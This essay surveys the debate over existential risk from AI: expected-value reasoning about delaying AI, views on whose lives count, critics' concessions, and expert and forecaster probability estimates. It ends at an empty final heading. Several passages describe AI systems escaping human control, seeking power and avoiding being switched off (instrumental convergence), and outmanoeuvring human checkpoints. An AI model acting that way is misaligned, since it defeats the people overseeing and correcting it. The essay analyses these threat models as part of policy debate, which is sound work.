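# How conceding some AI risk moved the dispute to magnitudes, irreversibility and the burden of proof

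## From denying AI risk to weighing it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could not recover from it. They trace the danger to four sources: people who use AI to do harm on purpose (by designing a pathogen, for instance), competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape human control. Loss of control is the main worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive work.

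The same technology could do enormous good. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even roughly right, slowing AI down to make it safer would also delay the cures. Precaution here means any measure that accepts a loss now (delay, spending, restriction) to lower the chance of catastrophe. The cost of delay is the benefits lost because advanced AI arrives later, counted in lives, life-years or income.

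Some opponents of precaution deny that there is any AI risk. Others accept that there is some risk but argue that the downsides of precaution would outweigh its benefits. People can easily shift from one argument to the other in conversation, but the two require different evidence.

### Two arguments against precaution

The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied outright that AI posed such a risk in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He argued that a machine that set out to harm people would need intentions of its own, a direct grasp of the physical world, and enough understanding of humans to outwit them. Deep learning, the technique behind the advances of the time, supplied none of these, and Brooks thought they would most likely take centuries to develop. He concluded that worrying about evil AI was a waste of time.

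Brooks never asks how many people a hostile AI might kill or what it would cost to guard against one, and the argument doesn't require it. If the chance of a disaster is zero, then the chance times the harm is also zero, however large the harm, and a precaution that costs anything at all costs too much. The whole case hangs on one claim about what machines can do and when. (It also covers only part of the danger. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't need the AI to have intentions.)

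Anyone who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" rather than "impossible" needs to estimate its probability to judge which precautions are justified. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people works out at 8,000 deaths on average, which would justify some precautions and not others. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, treated the risk as unlikely but not impossible. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control. Yet they wrote of "low likelihood", and the panel favoured an inexpensive precaution, more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Their interim report has no estimate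 of how low the likelihood was.

Someone who concedes some AI risk but argues that precaution does more harm has to compare two quantities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this kind of case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), likening the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. To decide, the patient needs to know how dangerous the operation is and how long she would live without it. People who want precaution have to make the same comparison, because knowing that AI might kill everyone isn't enough to decide whether to wait six weeks or twenty years.

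### The comparison in one line

The standard tool for choices like this is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For precaution against a single catastrophe, the calculation fits on one line.

**Precaution pays if the drop in the probability of catastrophe, times the loss, exceeds the cost of the precaution.**

In symbols this is Δp × L > C, where Δp is the drop in probability, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost.

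An invented example shows how it works. A country of 10 million people has built a powerful medical AI. If the government switches it on today, there is a 2% chance that everyone in the country dies. A year of further testing would bring the chance down to 1.5%. But the system would save 30,000 lives over that year, and testing gives them up. The drop is half a percentage point, and half a percent of 10 million is 50,000. Testing therefore avoids 50,000 expected deaths at a cost of 30,000, and the government should test. (Strictly, the cost is slightly under 30,000, since a system that kills everyone on the first day saves nobody.)

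Now suppose a year of testing only gets the chance down to 1.8%. That drop of 0.2 percentage points is worth 20,000 lives, and the government should go ahead. The danger today is 2% in both cases, and the only difference is how much of it the year of testing removes. This is easy to miss because public argument tends to focus on how large the danger is. Someone who puts the danger at 20% and thinks testing is useless has no reason to wait the year, although they may have a very good reason never to switch the system on.

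The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe, p, at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. If a year of testing removes a quarter of the risk, as in the drop from 2% to 1.5%, it saves a quarter of p × 10 million lives, which equals 30,000 when p is 1.2%. The government should test if the risk is above 1.2% and launch if it is below. If testing removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even risk rises to 3%.

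A break-even risk is therefore meaningless without the choice it applies to. It can be much higher when the choice is between launching now and never launching. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates about 97% for that choice, assuming that success would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. That figure doesn't help us decide whether to spend another year testing.

### What goes into it

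Applying the comparison to real AI requires knowing the probability of catastrophe, the size of the loss, the benefits a delay would postpone, how much risk it would remove, and whether each error can be undone.

People in the field use p(doom) to mean a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure means little until the speaker states the event, the period and the conditions. For example, a person could accept "10% by 2100 if nobody slows down" and reject "10% if someone builds superintelligence in the next decade". The size of the loss depends on whose lives count, which is a question of ethics more than forecasting. Delaying AI would also delay benefits such as medicine and economic growth, and perhaps protection, since a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent wars and pandemics.

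The amount of risk that a delay removes is probably the hardest of the five to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of cosmic dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build. If the odds were fixed, a delay would only postpone the same roll. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two opposing effects of slower research: it gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the world exposed for longer to the systems of each level. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's delay removes the most risk at the start of a period of rapid AI progress, removes less as the period goes on, and adds risk from about the sixteenth month, because by then the current AI model is already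 dangerous and there is little left for new safety knowledge to prevent. These results come from a model whose assumptions can be disputed, but they show that Δp can be negative, in which case the delay fails the comparison even if nothing is lost by waiting.

The remaining consideration is reversibility. People commonly call a delay recoverable because a government that tests for a year can still launch the year after, and can hurry if the tests show that the fear was exaggerated. After extinction, nobody is left to correct the mistake. Economists call part of this difference option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves one free to act on what one learns later. The calculations above leave it out. A year of testing might reveal that the true danger is 10%, in which case the government could decide not to launch, but the figure of 50,000 lives doesn't include the value of that possibility.

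The delay is recoverable only for the country as a whole, because the deaths of 30,000 people during the year of testing are permanent. Starting precautions late can also have permanent consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if people wait for more advanced systems before acting, it may be too late.

### Whose lives count

How bad extinction is depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, these are only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, so the loss also includes all later generations.

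In the invented country, two people who agree on every fact about the machine could still give the government opposite advice, depending on which view they hold. Suppose that without a catastrophe the country would have 125,000 births a year for the next 8,000 years, a billion people in all. On the person-affecting view, the catastrophe would mean the loss of 10 million lives. This view doesn't count the billion, because if the catastrophe happens they never exist and so can't be harmed by it. On the impersonal view, the loss is 1.01 billion. The less productive testing lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. On the person-affecting view, that saves 20,000 expected lives, too few to justify losing 30,000. On the impersonal view, it saves about 2 million, many times more than enough.

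In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applies the impersonal version of the argument to the whole universe. Advanced technology would let enormous numbers of people live around other stars, so each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk still matters more than speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives and a delay only a tiny fraction. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. This conclusion rests on the assumptions that future lives count in full and that a delay does no harm beyond the lost time. If both hold, almost any real reduction in risk outweighs almost any delay that people could cause.

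Bostrom found no such easy answer on the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the distant future, sudden extinction takes about 40 years from each living person. That is a terrible loss, but it is comparable to the losses from poverty and disease and doesn't outweigh everything else. If some people alive today could live that long, they have far more to lose from extinction, but also far more to lose from dying of old age before the technology arrives, so speed has to be balanced against safety. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes up this side of the problem and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. It does not retract the 2003 paper, which answers a different question. The 2026 figures depend on the person-affecting view, so anyone who uses them is also accepting that view of who counts.

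### From 2009 to 2026

People have weighed speed against safety since at least 2003, but for years most AI researchers saw no need to. In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, recalled a mood of careful study, "no high urgency" and a feeling that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Brooks's essay dates from about the same time. In 2023 the argument reached a wide public through two open letters, one asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems and the other placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help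 build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei's September essay went further and called for slowing down now. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced support, as did Elon Musk, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

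Much of the 2026 dispute is about what harm a slowdown would do and how much risk it would remove. Donald Trump objects in Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. Zuckerberg argues that companies already face "significant liability" and so have enough reason to train their models safely; if so, a coordinated slowdown would remove little extra risk. Amodei changed position on what a delay could achieve, writing in the September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to slow down but thinks a year or two is nowhere near enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues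 that getting the risk "very small" takes many years, more than the American lead over China allows, and so probably requires an international agreement.

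## Identify exactly what a critic has conceded

A critic who says that AI is dangerous may have conceded very little. They may mean fake videos or lost jobs, which are not existential catastrophes. Even a critic who means extinction could think it barely conceivable or quite likely. Such a critic might be conceding that an existential catastrophe is possible, that it is likely enough to matter, that it is likely if someone builds very capable AI, or that the risk is substantial but worth accepting. Each of these concessions rules out some older objections but not others.

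### Four concessions

A critic who grants that a catastrophe is possible gives up only the flat denial that Brooks made in 2014. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google's deep-learning group, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he wrote that he couldn't prove AI won't drive humans to extinction, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe us out. One can say the same of any disaster that breaks no law of physics, so his second statement concedes little more than his first.

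Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues granted somewhat more in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They wrote that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility", and that even AI far short of superintelligence could kill millions, for example if someone built it into a nuclear strike system. But they thought extinction extremely unlikely. They argued that because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy, and that every step towards such an economy would give people a chance to stop. They concluded only that this risk shouldn't rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, though some research on it is worthwhile.

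Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely enough to matter can no longer dismiss it as too improbable, but can still doubt that any particular measure would help. The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes roughly this position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that until recently he worried more about climate change, and that he still doesn't know how worried he ought to be about AI. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety anyway, because the stakes are so high. He points out that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

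A critic can also grant that a catastrophe is likely *if* someone builds very capable AI. That critic can no longer count on such a system being kind to us, or on our being able to simply unplug it. The critic can still say that nobody will build one for a long time, or that we can choose not to. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, once made that choice sound easy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reply to the idea of a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer": "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Pinker was granting the danger only for the sake of argument. If a critic grants it in earnest, the reply dismisses the risk only while nobody is trying to build such a system. Once companies are trying, "don't build one" is a demand for precaution, with all the drawbacks that go with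 it.

The critic who concedes the most says that the risk is substantial but worth accepting. This critic accepts the arguments about danger and objects only to what we would have to give up to avoid it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) says that never developing superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk", and expects that a pause would scare off investors and nearly halt progress.

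People can think AI poses a high risk of extinction and still work on it, either because they want the benefits or because they hope to make the technology safer from the inside. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% in a September 2026 post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. That undermines an inference in the Noema essay. Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers wouldn't want to halt all AI research, and took this as a sign that the researchers, at some level, think extinction is remote.

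### What becomes of the older objections

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three arguments that critics make in interviews and opinion pieces, and tested each premise. None of the arguments depends on catastrophe being impossible, so a critic can concede that it is possible and still make all three.

The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues divide it into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who would rather regulate themselves, companies steering public discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI instead of today's. They found little support for the idea that extinction talk leads, through these effects, to neglect of present harm. ChatGPT explains the surge of investment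 better than warnings about extinction do, and the governor of California signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They accept that there could be some trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for example, might not reduce the risk of extinction. For a critic who has granted a real risk, distraction becomes one drawback to weigh against the benefits of precaution, and the critic has to say how much attention precaution takes up.

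The argument from human frailty rests on the premise that AI could threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. Its conclusion is that, since we already have reason to guard against those failings, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a disaster could also occur when someone combines the results of scattered researchers who each behaved sensibly. If a defender counts that as a human failing too, then every technological accident comes from human failings and the premise is uninformative. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the takeover scenarios.

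Critics who make the checkpoints argument concede that superintelligence might arrive with goals that conflict with ours, but they expect people to have several chances to intervene. The Noema essay relies on this argument, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists, because a system that plans and persuades far better than people do could probably get money and resources without anyone knowingly helping it. Before then, people can still decide not to build it, and Swoboda and colleagues regard the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause as a practical use of that chance. Critics of precaution who say we needn't worry because we can always stop therefore can't consistently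 object to every proposal to stop.

### Who moved and who did not

Schmidt partly changed his mind. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, but Swoboda and colleagues note that he had in mind people misusing it, not a superintelligence. That warning is compatible with everything he said in 2016 about switching off the computers.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, moved further. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, did not expect such capabilities for decades. He now stresses that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend.

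Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, changed his views in stages. In 2008 he wrote a blog post called "The Singularity Is Far", about the point at which machine intelligence rapidly outpaces ours. In 2022 he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI, and Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reports that he confessed to having thought only months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing. In March 2023 Aaronson proposed a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said that his own might be as high as 2%. This number measures the risk he would tolerate, not the risk he expects, or p(doom). By September 2026 he thought that the singularity had "already started", in a passage quoted by Tabarrok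 (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. In that passage Aaronson concedes a great deal about what AI can do and writes of "terrors", but he gives no probability of extinction.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, didn't change his position. In 2019 he argued in Scientific American, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" to the BBC in 2023 and "complete B.S." to the Wall Street Journal in 2024. Pinker has made the same argument, mocking the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, readers who quoted that line answered that he had missed instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and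 without being switched off. A machine could therefore seek power without any lust for it, and Pinker's objection doesn't address that possibility.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has barely changed his view on extinction. In an interview published in the Taipei Times (2023), he said he was not that concerned about it, "at least for now", but worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control well. In September 2026 he wrote that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He still rejected the extinction scenarios, because he had never seen a careful account of how a superintelligence with a motive to kill could kill everyone.

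That objection applies to extinction, but an existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. In the same essay, Marcus writes that helping Anthropic and OpenAI grow so powerful could be among the worst things people have ever done, because it concentrates so much power in so few hands. He doesn't say that the concentration would be permanent. If it were, it could amount to the lasting dystopia that Hendrycks and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe. A critic who rejects claims about extinction may therefore still accept that AI poses an existential risk.

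### Optimists and risk theorists

Some people who now argue against slowing down never denied the risk, so counting them as converts is a mistake. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in March 2023 that existential risk from AI was a distant possibility, like every other particular future one might imagine, and that people should go ahead anyway. That same month, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Cowen runs with Alex Tabarrok, introduced a scathing dismissal by Pinker with the words "He is harsh, but my view is not far from his". The two statements are consistent if "distant" means too remote to act on. The blog has since posted the abstract of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but without comment, so the post is not evidence that Cowen accepts the paper's calculations.

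Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, was already arguing in 2023 against an indefinite pause. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but thinks a low enough risk may be worth taking for the medical advances they would otherwise miss.

Bostrom was already weighing existential risk against the losses from delay in 2003, and he retracted nothing when he later stressed those losses. It is therefore wrong to describe him as a sceptic who came to accept the risk or a believer who came to doubt it.

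### Pinker's signature

Pinker is the hardest case to classify. He expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote a well-known forecast of AI takeover, lists what Pinker said afterwards in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He recalls a 2022 debate about language models that couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, and Pinker expected them not to. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker's objection no longer holds, whether or not he withdraws it.

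Pinker (2026) has withdrawn nothing he said about extinction. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in September, has a subtitle describing the dangers of AI as "real", but in the letter he stands by the claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

Then, in November, he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risk, led the statement, which came out the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The statement begins by accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even though the company itself warns that such AI could slip out of human hands or give a few people too much power. A person could think the warning was nonsense and still agree that the company is behaving badly by its own standards,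 so the signature doesn't show that he thinks AI might wipe us out.

The closing sentence goes further and calls Anthropic's attempt to amass power "reckless". That word implies a risk, but the risk could simply be too much power in one company, and the statement never mentions extinction. The list of names also suggests that the statement doesn't concede any particular level of extinction risk. It includes Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns under the name Beff Jezos for building AI faster, and the two would probably not agree on an estimate of that risk.

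By signing the statement, Pinker criticised a company but conceded nothing about extinction, as his own writing shows. Five days after the statement appeared, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom and again ridiculed the latter. On 27 November he appeared on the sceptic Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode that Shermer (2026) titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

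### Refusing the trade-off

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the choice between speed and survival. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their main reason is that better AI methods change the world only after someone turns them into products and other people reorganise their work around them. Reorganising work is slow, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes can kill. They also think that people who talk about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. In their view, people decide how much power to give an AI system and can use AI to monitor it.

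If this is right, a delay does less good and less harm. It removes little risk, because there is no launch day on which everyone might die. Training a new model a year later also wouldn't delay cures by a full year, because hospitals would take many years to adopt them anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because they think this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those companies failed. They would rather spend on resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, and on research into the risks. They call an AI that catastrophically pursues the wrong goals speculative rather than impossible, which puts them close to the Noema essay.

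The deciding question is how quickly people hand work over to AI. A model can solve a famous mathematics problem without gaining control of a power station, so rapid progress in ability doesn't by itself refute the argument from slow adoption. That argument looks weakest inside the AI companies, where no hospital or regulator slows adoption. Bengio points out that a single AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, possibly all within one corporation. Those copies could speed up the research that produces their successors. If that happens, slow adoption in the rest of the economy won't offer much protection.

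### Is weighing a new form of denial?

Climate policy gives a reason to be suspicious when a critic concedes a risk but opposes acting on it. *Discourses of Climate Delay* (Lamb et al., 2020) catalogues arguments that accept climate change but still justify doing little about it, including some that emphasize the downsides of action. The argument that AI might kill us but slowing down would also lead to deaths could be of the same kind. Bengio says that arguments for speeding up often come from very rich people and corporate lobbyists who stand to profit.

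One reply is that governments weigh lives against other considerations whenever they set a speed limit or approve a drug, and nobody calls that denial. Bengio makes a similar judgment when he accepts that advanced AI could bring immense benefits but concludes that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later to control the risks. Gowers's figure of eight million lives comes from the same kind of calculation. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

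A critic is weighing the risk rather than denying it if some level of risk would change their answer. Aaronson named a figure. Barnett accepts that a high enough chance of extinction would make delay rational. Richards and colleagues gave no figure but described what would alarm them, such as governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. A critic who grants that a catastrophe is "possible" but opposes every precaution, however small the burden, is in effect treating the risk as zero, and keeps Brooks's conclusion without having to defend his premise.

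Richards and colleagues liken the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however small its probability. That is a fair objection to arguments from infinite losses, but eight billion lives is a finite number, and a large probability of losing them matters on any ordinary weighing of risks. They also observe that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so improbable. The comparison helps their case only if an AI catastrophe is about as improbable, which is in dispute.

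Critics can also unfairly hold risks and benefits to different standards. Anyone who argues that delay would postpone cures for most diseases has assumed that AI will become extraordinarily capable, so they can't then dismiss the danger on the grounds that it never will.

### How much a few names can show

These people are a poor sample because they are famous and write a lot, and because a change of mind makes a better story than a settled view. A survey is a useful check. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, so belief in a substantial risk was not a fringe view among researchers by then. But one survey can't show a change, and Alexander's remark that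 the numbers would probably be higher now is a guess. To find a trend, someone would have to ask comparable people the same question over several years, and also ask whether they thought the risk was worth accepting.

The individual histories cast doubt on one popular account, that critics denied the risk until denial became embarrassing and then switched to complaining about what would be lost by delay. Schmidt, Bengio and Gowers became more worried, and none of them took up that complaint. Cowen, Barnett and Bostrom stress those losses, but they had granted some risk from early on. Aaronson comes closest to fitting the account, and he was prepared to accept a risk of about 2%.

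## Put a probability on the catastrophe

Aaronson's 2% was the most risk he would accept. Checking whether the actual risk exceeds a limit like that requires an estimate of it, and experts' estimates vary enormously. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks an AI-caused existential catastrophe is 99% likely, with LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. These two disagree about the risk itself, but in less extreme cases people often give different numbers because they are answering different questions.

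### Fix the question first

People who state the event and the deadline for their p(doom) often still don't say whether it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody builds it by 2100, and a 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by then if somebody does. Her overall figure is

**25% × 20% = 5%.**

(Weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, which would raise the probability.) She can truthfully give her p(doom) as 20% or as 5%. Her answer also depends on the deadline. If she sees only a 5% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2040, her p(doom) for 2040 is about 1%.

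The right figure depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to let a company switch on a finished superintelligence should use the 20%, because by then there is no doubt that such a machine can exist. The 5% is the right figure for comparing AI with the century's other dangers, such as pandemics.

The conditional and unconditional figures converge as people become more confident that advanced AI is coming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the price. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, but if such AI were enough to create the danger,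 a conditional 20% would fall only to an unconditional 16%.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. One random group of 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A second group of 661 estimated the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A third group answered the first group's question with a time limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

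These answers don't fit together well, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair if the claim is that a typical researcher puts the risk at several percent. But the survey is too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 10%, and the case for an expensive precaution could depend on that difference.

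The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, which makes it less likely that worried people were keener to reply. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the headline figure isn't due to enthusiasts for the topic. It does, however, include the answers of many people who had barely considered the question. Field likewise found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

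Answers look very different in a sample that does select for interest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the same question before the event, gave a median answer in the 40–60% bracket.

AI Impacts also comes closest to showing a trend, because it repeats its questions. It asked two extinction questions in both 2022 and 2023, and the median answer to each stayed the same, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording. Alexander cites a 2024 figure of more than half, which may be a rise or may only reflect which wording he chose.

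Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. On another question, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. If 58% see that much risk and 65% don't favor slower progress, at least 23% must hold both views. Conceding the risk while opposing a slowdown was therefore a common position among AI researchers by 2023.

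AI researchers know how AI works, but Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023, the researchers they surveyed expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in three years.

### Forecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The participants argued in stages and had incentives to share their best arguments. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The survivors could recover,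 so this isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the superforecasters' median for extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. Its members answered questions for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) in May and June 2026, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

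| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
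| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at about 3%, eight times the superforecasters' figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent" and left out the superforecasters' lower figure. Experts were also gloomier about extinction from any cause by 2100, for which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* lists medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Users of the prediction site Metaculus fall between the two groups. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which mainly studies how much risk a planner should tolerate, puts their mean at 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with AI contributing about three points.

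The panel's figures are conditional, so combining them into one overall risk requires a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that panel members expected 23% of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality. This is a forecast of the panel's choices, not a probability that the scenario will occur. The institute's earlier wording suggested that it was a probability, and the institute corrected the text after readers objected. If the probability were 23%, and every other future were as safe as the slow scenario, the overall risk would be 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or just under 4%. Including the panel's moderate scenario would presumably raise that figure.

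Superforecasters considered smaller AI disasters likely. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. Some panel members expected such events to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

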